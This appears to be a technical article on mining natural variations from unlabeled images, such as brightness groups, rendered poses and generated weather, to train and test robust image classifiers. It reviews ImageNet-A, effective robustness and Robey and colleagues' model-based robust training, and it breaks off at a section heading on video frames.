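# Mining Natural Variations from Unlabeled Images and Text to Make Models Robust

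## What natural variations are, how they are mined and how robustness is measured

Machine-learning models often lose accuracy when the data they are used on differ from their training data. Researchers call such a difference a distribution shift, and a model is robust to the extent that it stays accurate under one. Lighting, viewpoint, setting and wording all vary in ordinary use. Large collections of photographs, video and text already contain many of these variations, even where nobody has labelled them. Mining means automatically searching such a collection for examples of a chosen variation, which can then be used to train or test a model.

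Much of the evidence comes from image classifiers, models that assign a picture to one category from a fixed list. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes classifiers' predictions for a swimming American alligator. The predictions jumped between unrelated categories from one frame to the next, and included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel. The pictures had not been altered. The categories came from ImageNet, the field's standard collection, which has about 1.2 million training photographs and 50,000 validation photographs in 1,000 categories, including "American alligator".

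### Which changes go with errors

Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, set out to explain such errors by annotating the photographs themselves. For each category they picked three typical images, the ones that a ResNet-50 (a 50-layer network that serves as a common reference) classified correctly with the highest probability. Trained annotators then compared every validation image, and 12,000 training images, with the typical three. They ticked whichever of 16 factors differed, such as pose, background, lighting, texture or an object in the way, and wrote a short description. The researchers used the description to choose one main factor per image, and compared 2,200 models by an error ratio:

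error ratio = (1 − accuracy on images with the factor) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means that the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with 84% overall accuracy, the ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, occlusion and subcategory (an unusual breed or type within the class). Its error rate was 16% overall but about a third on images with any one of these factors. The pattern hardly varied with architecture or training method. Pose and background, which annotators marked on most images, had comparatively little effect on the error rate.

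That last result needs careful reading because pose or background is the main change in almost 60% of the validation images, so these two factors largely set the average that the ratio compares them with. Texture is the main change in only 283 images. Even if the transformer erred on pose images at half its average rate, pose would account for about 1,200 errors and texture for fewer than 100. Label quality also complicates the result, because Youbi Idrissi and colleagues found that the original ImageNet labels are least accurate on the factors where the best models do worst.

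Photographs also show objects from a narrow range of angles. *Objaverse* (2022) notes that few people would photograph a television from behind. *The Robustness Limits of SoTA Vision Models to Natural Variation* (Ibrahim, Garrido and colleagues, 2022) tested models outside that range by rendering 3D objects from 54 categories into about 7 million images. The study trained a final layer on each of eleven existing networks, mostly with objects in a standard setting, and then varied one factor at a time on new objects. Accuracy fell on average by 42 percentage points for pose, 26 for background and 23 for size, but by only 6 for position and 2 for the colour of the light. Both papers are consistent with models coping with the poses that photographers favour and failing on the rest.

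Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the difference between factors arises because standard training already includes pixel edits that imitate colour casts and sideways moves, but such edits cannot turn an object around. Edits also have side effects. In the ImageNet-X experiments, stronger random colour changes during training made a ResNet-50 more robust to colour and brightness but less robust to pose. These limitations are a large part of the reason to look for real examples.

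### Natural and synthetic, same answer and different answer

A natural variation is a change in the input that arises in the world or in human writing, such as dusk, a new camera angle or a typing error. A synthetic variation is produced by a program, such as simulated snow, a colour filter or a scripted typing error. A painting of a dog is natural because a person made it. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) make nearly the same distinction in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, based on whether someone modified an existing image to test robustness. The rendered objects of Ibrahim and colleagues are synthetic by either criterion, even though the paper's title uses the word "natural".

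Synthetic changes are easy to make, and whoever makes them knows exactly what changed. Researchers have to find a natural change first and then check what else differs. This is easiest with paired data, which show the same thing under different conditions, such as one street corner at noon and at midnight. Unpaired data show different things under each condition, such as some corners at noon and others at midnight.

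Whether a model's output should change does not depend on how much of the input changes. Suppose a model must decide from a photograph of a crossing whether a car may go, and the traffic light is green. Photographing the crossing at dusk with the light still green alters nearly every pixel, but the answer should stay the same, so this is a label-preserving change. If the light turns red, the answer should reverse even though very few pixels differ, which makes this a label-changing one. The same distinction applies to text. For a model that judges whether a review is favourable, changing "the plot is good" to "the plot is godo" should not affect the verdict, but changing it to "the plot is not good" should reverse it.

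Training rewards the model for giving equal outputs when a change preserves the label and different outputs when it changes the label. If a traffic light turning red is mistaken for a harmless variation, training on the two photographs as equivalent teaches the model to ignore traffic lights. Whether a change preserves the label also depends on the task. For example, dusk changes the correct answer for a model that estimates the time of day.

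Models fail both by reacting to irrelevant changes and by missing relevant ones. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, gives the example of a classifier that labels a fish on a grass field a rabbit, although the background should make no difference. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of models that handle images and text together, describes tests of the opposite failure. These tests swap the colours of two objects or move one across the scene so that the correct answer changes, but the model often gives the same answer as before.

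### The four steps of mining

The miner first chooses a pool, which is the collection to search, and then a signal that reveals the variation, such as a caption, a location stamp, the closeness of two frames in a video, or a classifier's mistakes. The miner then filters out bad finds and uses the rest for training or testing.

ImageNet-A, a test set that Hendrycks and colleagues built, shows the whole sequence. Their pool was photographs from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo, and their signal was failure by two ResNet-50s. They ran each network on ten crops of every photograph and deleted the photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then kept at most 15 photographs of any one confusion, such as Persian cat for lynx, and people selected the final images by hand. For dragonflies, the networks' filter reduced 81,413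 photographs to 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced those to 1,452, and people selected 80. Hundreds more would have qualified, but there wasn't time to select them.

About one photograph in a thousand remained, and every stage relied on human work. iNaturalist's users had named the species, and the ResNet-50s had been trained on ImageNet's labelled photographs. The researchers set the 15% threshold and the limit of 15 by hand. Graduate students memorised the list of classes so they could reject photographs that showed two of them, and spent several months on the selection. "Unlabeled" usually means only that nobody has labelled the pool for the task at hand. Supervision still comes from category names, captions, thresholds and pretrained classifiers, including those that assign labels to unlabeled examples (pseudo-labels).

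### Contrastive learning, CLIP and LAION

Contrastive learning is a way of training on pairs. A network turns each example into a list of numbers, its representation, and training pulls the representations of paired examples together and pushes those of other examples apart. For a pair (a, b) the usual quantity to minimise is

loss = −log [ exp(s(a, b)/τ) / Σₖ exp(s(a, k)/τ) ]

where s measures the similarity of two representations, k runs over b and the examples that do not match a, and the constant τ sets how heavily near misses count. SimCLR, a widely used version, makes its pairs by cropping and recolouring one photograph in two random ways, so the variation is synthetic. Mined pairs can take their place.

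CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, applies the same principle to images and captions. OpenAI trained an image network and a text network on about 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching images and captions similar representations. The model can then score how well any image matches any text. It can classify an image without further training by comparing it with "a photo of a dog", "a photo of a cat" and so on. It can also search a pool of images for a condition described in words.

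LAION is a family of public datasets of captioned web images, ranging from hundreds of millions to billions of image-caption pairs. Its builders kept only pairs that CLIP scored as a good match. This filter removes many poorly matched pairs, but it may also remove unusual views that CLIP scores badly.

### The shared tests

Most image studies report results on some of the same six tests. One of them, ImageNet-A, contains 7,500 photographs in 200 of the ImageNet categories. DenseNet-121, a network that was not used to filter the photographs, classified about 2% of them correctly, compared with an estimated 90% for graduate students.

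*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the only synthetic test of the six. It applies each of 15 corruptions to the validation images at five strengths, and the corruptions fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather and digital effects (*RobustART*, 2021). ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 renditions, including toys, paintings and sculptures, of objects from 200 categories.

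ImageNetV2 is a second ImageNet test set, collected by following the original procedure as closely as possible. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points on the new set and attributes the drop to slightly harder images.

Crowd workers took the photographs in ObjectNet under instructions that controlled background, rotation and viewpoint (*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, 2021). The dataset has 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which are shared with ImageNet, and *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) cites a 40 to 45% drop in performance relative to ImageNet. Clutter may account for part of the drop. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticizes the original evaluation for giving classifiers whole scenes with several objects instead of cropping to the object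 being classified. Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remains after allowing for problems with the labels.

ImageNet-Vid-Robust comes from Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* It has 1,109 "anchor" frames, each from a different video, together with up to ten frames before and ten after. The pm-0 score is plain accuracy on the anchors. For pm-10, a model gets credit for an anchor only if it classifies every one of the neighbouring frames correctly:

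pm-k accuracy = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ max L(f(b), yᵢ)

Here N is the number of anchors, b ranges over the frames within k of anchor i that reviewers judged similar to it, f(b) is the model's prediction, yᵢ is the correct label, and L is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. A ResNet-50 scored 67.5% on pm-0 and 52.5% on pm-10. The measure is strict, since misclassifying one frame out of twenty lowers the score as much as misclassifying all twenty. It also depends on careful filtering. Human reviewers rejected 19% of 26,029 frame pairs, mostly because of fast motion or wrong labels. Without this filtering, the measured drop for one network would have been 1.8 points larger.

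### Effective robustness

A higher score on one of these tests may only mean that the model is more accurate in general. Taori and colleagues give the example of two hypothetical models. One scores 80% on ordinary data and 75% on shifted data, and the other scores 90% and 76%. The second model scores higher on shifted data, but its accuracy drops by 14 points under the shift, compared with 5 points for the first.

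Their remedy, effective robustness, is accuracy under shift minus the accuracy that a model's ordinary score would predict:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. The prediction β comes from a line fitted to baseline models, those trained on ImageNet alone with no special measures for robustness. The fit is straight only after a logit transformation, logit(x) = ln(x/(1 − x)), which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. In full, β(x) = expit(w·logit(x) + b), where expit undoes the logit, and w and b are the slope and intercept of the line.

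Suppose that the fit gives w = 1 and b = −0.6. For the first imaginary model, logit(0.80) is 1.39, subtracting 0.6 leaves 0.79, and expit converts that to a predicted accuracy of 68.7%. The model scored 75%, so its effective robustness is +6.3 points. The second model's predicted accuracy, calculated the same way, is 83.2%. It scored 76%, so its effective robustness is −7.2 points.

Real gains are smaller. EfficientNet-L2, a Google model that used 300 million extra images, scored 88.3% on ImageNet. Its predicted loss on ImageNetV2, based on the baseline, was 8.6 points. The actual loss was 7.5 points, so ρ was +1.1 points.

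An intervention can produce a positive ρ and still make a model worse, so Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that the intervention causes. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand tiny worst-case edits to pixels, had an average ρ of +6.7 points on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, but it lowered the pm-10 accuracy of ResNet-50s by an average of 8.5 points.

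### What Taori and colleagues found, and what has changed since

The 2020 study tested 204 existing ImageNet models under 213 conditions. These included seven natural shifts, including ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and two sets of video frames, as well as synthetic corruptions, style changes and adversarial edits. The main finding was that robustness to synthetic shifts rarely carried over to natural ones. Across models with some special training, effective robustness on ImageNetV2 correlated at only 0.24 with average accuracy under corruptions, and at −0.05 with accuracy under adversarial attack. One network trained on images with altered colour saturation lost 1 point under saturation changes, where a baseline lost 12, but on video frames it lost 18 points and the baseline lost 19.

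The transfer was not nil everywhere. On ImageNet-R, a combination of two synthetic augmentation methods reached an effective robustness of 11.2 points.

Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, and the gains were small. Some models trained on a billion Instagram pictures had an effective robustness of about 1.5 points on ImageNetV2, while one trained on 300 million images from a Google collection had −0.23. Training on random fractions of ImageNet changed accuracy but not effective robustness, which suggests that the quantity of data alone did not produce the gains.

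Accuracy on ImageNet-A followed a different pattern from the other test sets. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 whose mistakes were used to build it scored near chance, and above that level each extra percentage point on ImageNet came with at least 8 more on ImageNet-A. A test mined from one model's mistakes is hardest for models of about the same accuracy, and later models improve on it quickly.

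The linear relation behind β has held up fairly well. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) also found it for satellite images and wildlife photographs, though it was weaker for some synthetic corruptions and for tissue slides. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to reverse the relation, so that shifted accuracy falls as ordinary accuracy rises. Mined data often have both, so researchers need to check that the relation holds before subtracting β.

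CLIP and other models trained on web-scale data at first appeared to have far more effective robustness than anything in the 2020 study. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) traced much of this advantage to the choice of ordinary test. ImageNet matches the training data of ImageNet models but is somewhat shifted for models trained on web captions, so those models score lower on it. The line then predicts lower accuracy for them on the shifted test, and any accuracy above that prediction looks like robustness. When the researchers took the ordinary test from YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs, the ImageNet models looked more robust.

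Shi and colleagues then predicted shifted accuracy from two ordinary tests at once, one for each training source:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁·logit(x) + w₂·logit(y) + b)

With ImageNet as the only ordinary test, the LAION-trained models had an average effective robustness of 5.96 points across four shifted tests. With both ordinary tests, the average fell to 0.00. The fit based on both tests was also much better, explaining 98% of the variation on ImageNet-R, compared with 22% for the fit based on ImageNet alone.

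The web-trained models can still have high accuracy on shifted images, which may be all that matters to someone who only wants a working classifier. The correction removed only their advantage beyond what their ordinary accuracy predicts. It requires knowing what each model trained on, which rules out models with private data. It also assumes that the two ordinary tests resemble each other more than either resembles the shifted one.

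*LAION-C* (2025) points out that LAION already contains the kinds of corruption in ImageNet-C, which makes ImageNet-C a poor test of how models trained on LAION handle unfamiliar corruptions. The paper introduces six new corruptions, on which the best models matched or beat the best human observers. Researchers still use the older natural tests. *Prompting without Panic* (2025) and *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) both include ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A among their natural shifts.

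*What Does Attention Transfer Transfer?* (2026) uses "effective robustness" differently, to mean shifted accuracy divided by ordinary accuracy, and notes the conflict with the older meaning. By this definition, the two imaginary models score 0.94 and 0.84. The calculation does not use a baseline line, so these scores cannot be compared directly with figures based on the older definition.

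## Splitting a dataset by brightness and contrast, then learning to generate the change

The signal used to mine natural variation can be as simple as average brightness. In *Model-Based Robust Deep Learning*, Robey, Hassani and Pappas (2020) sorted photographs by brightness and contrast, trained a network to turn images from one group into images resembling the other, and then trained classifiers on its output. The photographs came from SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits cropped from street photographs, and GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs. The differences among the sorted photographs are natural variation, but the images the network generates are synthetic, even though it learned from real photographs.

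### Sorting photographs by their pixel values

Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 255 (full intensity). Robey and colleagues defined an image's brightness as its mean pixel value and its contrast as the difference between its largest and smallest pixel values. They set the thresholds by hand after looking at histograms of both measures, and describe the choice as somewhat subjective.

| Measure | Collection | Low | Medium | High |
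|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | SVHN | below 60 | 160 to 170 | above 180 |
| Brightness | GTSRB | below 40 | 85 to 125 | above 170 |
| Contrast | SVHN | below 80 | 90 to 100 | above 190 |
| Contrast | GTSRB | below 80 | 140 to 200 | above 230 |

The researchers left out images that fall between two bands. This is the only filtering step, and it removes borderline images, not wrong ones. Sorting requires no labels, but the classifier later needs them for the first group. Both collections are fully labeled, so the researchers withheld the second group's labels.

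The paper shows histograms and sample images but does not report how many images each group held. The low and high groups come from the ends of the distribution, so they may be small. If the dark group is small, a classifier trained on it may do badly on bright images partly because it had too few digits to learn from.

Pixel statistics are also only a rough guide to lighting. White digits on a black plate have a low mean brightness even in full sun, so the dark SVHN group probably mixes photographs taken in dim light with photographs of dark plates. Contrast depends on only two pixels, so a single glint can move a hazy picture into the high-contrast group. A mostly white traffic sign has a higher mean brightness than a mostly blue one in the same light, so the dark and bright groups may contain different proportions of each type of sign, which causes a problem at the next step.

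### Fitting a generator to two unpaired groups

Robey and colleagues call their network a model of natural variation and write it G(x, δ). It takes an image x and a short list of numbers δ, which selects one of the many ways in which the image could change. Because the groups are unpaired, no bright photograph of a given dark house number exists for comparison. The requirement therefore applies to the groups as wholes:

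P_B = G # (P_A × P_Δ)

Here P_A and P_B are the distributions of images in the first and second groups, and P_Δ is a simple distribution such as a Gaussian. The symbol # stands for the push-forward: draw an image from the first group and a δ at random, apply G, and take the distribution of the results. The condition holds if those results have exactly the distribution of the second group. Real networks meet it only approximately, so fitting means choosing the parameters θ that minimise some distance d between the two distributions:

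θ* = argmin d(P_B, G_θ # (P_A × P_Δ))

This condition does not require the generator to preserve the label. If 3s and 8s were equally common, a generator that turned every dark 3 into a bright 8 and every dark 8 into a bright 3 could satisfy it.

The problem is worse when the two groups contain different proportions of each type of sign. Suppose speed limits make up 30% of the dark signs and 50% of the bright ones. A generator that never changes a sign's type will produce 30% speed limits, so to meet the condition a generator must turn some other signs into speed limits. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the method, considers only generators that preserve the label. This is an assumption about G that the fitting procedure does not check.

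What keeps the digits intact in practice is mostly the design of the network. Robey and colleagues used MUNIT, an existing system for translating between two unpaired sets of images. It splits each image into a content code, which should hold what the image shows, and a style code, which should hold conditions such as brightness. The two groups share one space of content codes but have separate style codes, and each group has its own encoder and decoder. To brighten a dark digit, the dark group's encoder extracts the content code c, the system draws a new style code δ at random, and the bright group's decoder builds an image from the two:

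G(x, δ) = Dec_B(c(x), δ)

MUNIT's training combines four losses. The first is image reconstruction, which requires that encoding and then decoding an image return the original:

ℓ_image = E‖Dec_A(Enc_A(x_A)) − x_A‖₁ + E‖Dec_B(Enc_B(x_B)) − x_B‖₁

The second applies to content. After the decoder has built a translated image, encoding that image again should recover the content code it started from:

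ℓ_content = E‖Encᶜ_B(Dec_B(c_A, s_B)) − c_A‖₁ + the same term from B to A

The third does the same for the style code s_B, which stops the decoder from ignoring it. The fourth, the adversarial loss, comes from two further networks called discriminators. Each learns to tell real images of one group from translated ones, while the decoders learn to produce images that the discriminators cannot tell apart. This loss does the work of the distance d. The encoders and decoders minimise, and the discriminators maximise, the sum

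ℓ_adversarial + 10·ℓ_image + ℓ_content + ℓ_style

Even with these losses, the network could consistently swap threes and eights, since encoding the swapped image could still return the right code. Keeping the shape is presumably much easier to learn, and Robey and colleagues report that their fully trained generator preserved content. They had no step to discard any translated images whose digit or sign had changed.

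### Training the classifier against the generator

With the generator fixed, the classifier's weights w solve a min-max problem:

min_w E[ max_{δ∈Δ} ℓ(G(x, δ), y; w) ]

The inner maximisation searches for the version of a photograph on which the classifier has the highest loss ℓ. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights to reduce that loss, using the original label y. Ordinary adversarial training is the special case G(x, δ) = x + δ, where δ is a tiny edit to every pixel. A learned generator can alter the whole picture heavily, but only in directions it has learned. Its δ has only two numbers for SVHN and eight for GTSRB.

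Robey and colleagues let each of these numbers range from −1 to 1, but MUNIT draws its style codes from a standard Gaussian during training. About 47% of two-number codes drawn this way fall entirely within that range, compared with only about 5% of eight-number codes. The search for traffic signs, which uses eight numbers, therefore covers a small central part of the styles the generator learned to produce. Robey and colleagues say the range is not fundamental and leave other choices to future work.

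Finding the exact maximum is impractical, so the paper offers three approximations. Model-based robust training (MRT) draws δ at random k times and trains on the draw with the highest loss. Model-based adversarial training (MAT) takes k gradient ascent steps on δ to increase the loss, which requires a differentiable generator. Model-based data augmentation (MDA) trains on all k random versions without searching for the worst one. The standard settings were k = 10 for MRT and MAT and k = 3 for MDA, and all three also train on the original photograph with equal weight.

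MRT's search is weaker than a separate search for each photograph would be, because the published pseudocode compares the total loss of a whole batch and keeps or rejects all its δ values together. In a batch of 64, hard and easy draws largely cancel out. If each photograph's loss varied independently and roughly normally with δ, picking the worst of ten draws for each photograph would raise the average loss by about 1.5 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 when picking for the whole batch.

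An experiment on SVHN brightness fits this. With k = 1, MRT and MDA are the same procedure, and they scored 81.2% and 81.7%, so a half-point difference is within the noise. Raising k to 20 improved MRT only to 83.2%. MAT, which searches more thoroughly, scored 81.9% with one step but between 75.6% and 79.9% with five or more. Robey suggests in the thesis that diverse examples may matter more than worst-case ones. If so, the generator, and hence the mined groups, would be the important part of the method.

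### Accuracy on real changes of brightness and contrast

For the main comparison, the classifiers trained on labelled images from the first group and were tested on new images from the second. The generator also used unlabelled images from the second group. The classifier was small, with two convolutional and two fully connected layers. Robey and colleagues compared their methods with ordinary training, with adversarial training on tiny pixel edits, and with ADDA, a domain adaptation method that adjusts a trained classifier to new conditions using unlabelled images from them.

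| Shift | Ordinary | Adversarial | ADDA | MRT | MDA | MAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, dark to bright | 30.5% | 36.2% | 60.1% | 70.9% | 69.5% | 52.2% |
| SVHN, low to high contrast | 55.9% | 57.9% | 54.6% | 74.3% | 74.1% | 55.2% |
| GTSRB, dark to bright | 40.3% | 34.7% | 27.6% | 50.4% | 48.3% | 64.8% |
| GTSRB, low to high contrast | 44.5% | 41.9% | 14.7% | 68.4% | 69.4% | 55.1% |

MRT and MDA beat every baseline on all four shifts. On SVHN brightness, MRT scored 40 points higher than ordinary training and 11 higher than ADDA. MAT was erratic, scoring best on GTSRB brightness but slightly below ordinary training on SVHN contrast.

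The baselines are weaker than they look. ADDA did worse than ordinary training on six of the seven shifts in the full comparison, which included three synthetic shifts. It did so despite using extra data, so it may have been a poor fit for these tasks or badly tuned. It worked only on SVHN brightness, where its score was much closer to MRT's.

A more serious gap is that the SVHN and GTSRB comparisons omit simple ways of handling brightness and contrast. Both are arithmetic properties of the pixels here, so a program can change either by rescaling pixel values. One could scale every image to the same mean and range before classifying it, or vary brightness and contrast at random during training. Without these baselines, the comparisons cannot show that learning a generator from mined groups was necessary. In a later chapter of the thesis, Robey acknowledges that well-tuned ordinary training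 with modern architectures and augmentation had matched existing methods for generalising to new domains.

The paper also omits accuracy under the original conditions, so readers cannot calculate effective robustness or tell whether the training that improved results on bright images lowered accuracy on dark ones.

The size of the gains is also uncertain. On SVHN brightness with k = 10, MRT scores 82.6% in the experiment on k but 70.9% in the main comparison, although the paper describes the shift and setting as the same. MAT scores 75.7% and 52.2%, respectively. Robey and colleagues do not explain the differences.

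Robey's thesis gives yet another set of figures. On GTSRB brightness, using the ten largest classes, it reports 65.0% for ordinary training and 79.1% for MRT, compared with 40.3% and 50.4% in the paper. On SVHN contrast, it reports 35.2% and 58.1%, compared with 55.9% and 74.3%. MRT scores at least 10 points higher than ordinary training every time, so the direction of the effect is fairly secure, but the individual percentages are not.

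Two experiments in the thesis make the effect more credible. In one, the first group was SVHN's medium-brightness images and the second was all of SVHN, so the researchers had to select only one group. Accuracy on dark images rose from 55.8% with ordinary training to 77.4% with MRT. The other experiment ran a similar test with four classifier designs. Adding a third convolutional layer raised accuracy with ordinary training from about 50% to about 59%, but MRT still led by more than 20 points with every design. MAT was unstable again and fell to 32.1% with one of the larger networks, where ordinary training reached 59.6%.

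Robey and colleagues also tested whether the generator's quality matters. They saved copies of the SVHN contrast generator at eight points in its training, from 10 to 4,000 iterations, and trained a classifier with each. The earliest copy produced noise, and its classifier did about as well as one trained the ordinary way. Accuracy rose as the generator improved, so not every disturbance of the images helps equally. The method therefore depends on the generator being faithful, which nobody can guarantee. The paper acknowledges this as an open problem.

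### Reusing and combining generators

A fitted generator can be applied to other datasets. This is useful when, for example, someone has night photographs of European signs but only daytime photographs of American ones. Robey and colleagues fitted a generator to bright and dark GTSRB signs and used it to train classifiers on CURE-TSR, another traffic-sign dataset. On darkened CURE-TSR signs, accuracy rose from 47.6% with ordinary training to 73.0% with MRT. This is the best evidence for reuse because the generator learned from real differences in brightness, although a program darkened the test images.

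Reusing a generator worked less well when the datasets were less alike. A snow generator fitted to ImageNet pictures raised MRT's accuracy on snowy CURE-TSR signs from a baseline of 52.0% to 59.4%, while one fitted to CURE-TSR itself raised it to 74.0%. The ImageNet generator gave about a third of the gain. General photographs may be too unlike tightly cropped signs for one generator to work well on both.

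Generators can also be chained to cover two changes at once:

G(x, δ) = G₁(G₂(x, δ), δ)

One generator changes contrast and the other changes brightness. The training data doesn't need to contain any images with both changes. For SVHN, Robey and colleagues trained on images that were dark or had low contrast, and tested on images that were bright and had high contrast. MDA scored 67.2%, compared with 54.9% for ordinary training.

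Ordinary training scored higher here than its 30.5% on the brightness shift alone, even though both brightness and contrast shifted. This is probably because the training set now included low-contrast images, some of which would have been bright. A harder version removed that advantage by training on images that were dark or had high contrast and testing on bright, low-contrast ones. Ordinary training then scored 13.6%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing among ten digits, while MDA scored 49.9%. The formula gives both generators the same δ, so the chain cannot vary brightness and contrast independently, but using separate values would be an easy improvement.

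### The tests with synthetic variation

Although the paper's title refers to robustness to "natural" data, only the sorted SVHN and GTSRB images vary naturally. Programs produced the snow, rain and haze in CURE-TSR and the corruptions in ImageNet-C. Robey and colleagues state this in an appendix and defend synthetic changes as a useful stand-in, since few datasets record natural conditions. However, Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes rarely carried over to natural ones. The synthetic results are therefore evidence only that a generator can learn to imitate a program's effect.

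The CURE-TSR experiments test extrapolation to more severe conditions. The dataset grades each effect from level 0 (none) to level 5. The researchers fitted generators to unlabelled images from levels 0 and 2, trained MRT on labelled level 0 images, and tested at levels 3 to 5. Ordinary training had the advantage of labelled images from both levels 0 and 2, but at level 5 it scored 60.9% on snow and 47.5% on haze, compared with 70.7% and 70.1% for MRT.

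Training on generated images can reduce accuracy when the real change is slight. In the thesis version, which used levels 0 and 1, Robey reports that ordinary training was more accurate than MRT on mildly decolourised signs (88.4% versus 85.0%). MRT did better only at levels 4 and 5.

In a larger experiment on ImageNet-C, Robey and colleagues fitted a generator for each corruption, using clean and corrupted pictures from ten ImageNet classes. They then trained a ResNet-50 on fifty other classes and tested it on corrupted pictures from those fifty. Compared with ordinary training, MDA raised accuracy from 26.9% to 53.0% under the brightness corruption, from 16.3% to 36.0% under frost and from 20.9% to 31.1% under snow. The generator was trained on the same corruption used in the test, although on different classes, while ordinary training used no corrupted pictures.

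The other baseline was AugMix, which mixes several standard image edits during training and had no access to the test corruptions either. It reportedly scored 1.1% on snow, 0.7% on contrast and 0.6% on brightness. With fifty equally common classes, a network that always gave the same answer would score 2%. Its top-five scores on these corruptions, which count a picture as correct if the right class is among the five best guesses, were also below the 10% expected by chance. Yet on fog AugMix scored 29.1%, higher than MDA's 24.6%. This pattern suggests a failed training run or a scoring mistake, so MDA is better judged against ordinary training than by its large lead over AugMix.

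### Learning the change from true pairs

Several of these difficulties come from the missing pairs. Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Learning Perturbation Sets for Robust Machine Learning*, worked on the same problem at the same time but required pairs, each consisting of an image x and a changed version x̃ of it. Their generator g takes an image and a hidden code z, and the set of permitted changes is everything that it can produce from codes of limited length:

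S(x) = { g(z, x) : ‖z‖ ≤ ε }

Because the true changed image x̃ is known, they could define two properties of a good set. The first, the necessary subset property, is that the set contains a close approximation of x̃, so that a search for the worst case covers changes that really happen. The second, sufficient likelihood, is that the set gives x̃ a high probability, so that random draws are realistic enough to use as extra training data.

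Their generator is a conditional variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress the difference between two images into a code, then rebuild the changed image from the original and the code. Wong and Kolter proved that training it well enough guarantees both properties, with bounds that depend on the training loss.

Researchers can measure both properties on pairs the generator has never seen. For changes of lighting, the error was 0.006 when they searched for the code that best reproduced the real changed image, and averaged 0.049 for random codes. An unpaired generator can't be tested this way. Its output can look convincing, and a discriminator may accept it, but there is no photograph of the same house number in brighter light to compare it with.

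The lighting pairs came from an existing collection of real scenes, each photographed under several lighting conditions. Wong and Kolter used the learned set to train segmentation models, which assign a category to every pixel. They report that these models were robust to lighting changes, both in tests and with formal guarantees. Segmentation is too different a task to compare these results with those on SVHN and GTSRB, but there is much better evidence here that the generated changes resemble real lighting.

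Each paper describes the changes studied in the other as simple. Wong and Kolter argue that paired images let them learn more targeted and complex changes. Robey and colleagues reply that natural shifts are harder than the corruptions that pairs usually show, and that their own method needs no pairs. The choice between the methods depends largely on what data can be collected. To pair images by lighting, someone has to keep the camera in place and photograph every scene again under each lighting. Sorting an existing collection by its pixel values takes almost no work.

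### From sorted groups to described changes

The thesis next replaced hand-set thresholds with groups that already existed. In what Robey calls model-based domain generalization, generators, still built with MUNIT, learn to translate images between several training domains, and the classifier must give consistent answers before and after translation. The datasets include Camelyon17, which has tissue slides from several hospitals, and FMoW, which has satellite images. Images are grouped by their recorded source, so nobody has to guess which pixel statistic captures the difference.

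Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, dispensed with sorted groups altogether. They described each change in words, such as "in heavy snow", and relied on Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from text. For each of 100 ImageNet classes and each of 14 styles or weather conditions, they trained a slider, a small set of adjustments to the model's weights:

θ* = θ + s·θ_slider

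The scale s sets the severity, so the same picture can range from lightly dusted with snow to nearly buried, whereas the δ in a MUNIT generator has no labelled setting for severity. The drawback is that the variation now comes from whatever Stable Diffusion learned about snow from its own training images, which nobody has selected or inspected for this purpose.

Dünkel and colleagues also added the filter that the 2020 method lacked. A strong slider setting can destroy the object as well as change the weather, so they ran four checks on every image. Two compare the image with a text description using CLIP, and two compare it with the unshifted original using CLIP and another image network. An image fails if any two checks reject it. On hand-labelled examples, this filter removed 88% of the images that no longer showed the right class and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A filter based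 on CLIP text matching alone removed 90% of the bad images but also 36% of the good ones. Many of those good images were difficult, and removing them makes classifiers look more robust than they are.

The finished benchmark has 192,168 images and is mainly for testing. Dünkel and colleagues evaluated more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking could change with severity. For example, one vision transformer lost less accuracy than its rivals under a light painting style but more under a heavy one. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on the images also improved its accuracy on ImageNet-R by more than 10%.

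It is doubtful that generated weather is as hard for a classifier as real weather. Dünkel and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV, a collection of real photographs with weather labels, and compared its accuracy on real and generated conditions. Accuracy on generated snow, rain and fog stayed at about 95% up to a scale of 1.5 and began to fall at 2.0, but remained higher than on the real photographs. They attribute the difference to other problems in the real photographs, such as noise and low image quality. The generated weather may also be easier, and they acknowledge that differences between real and generated images can bias the results.

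## Using neighbouring video frames as natural changes of viewpoint and shape

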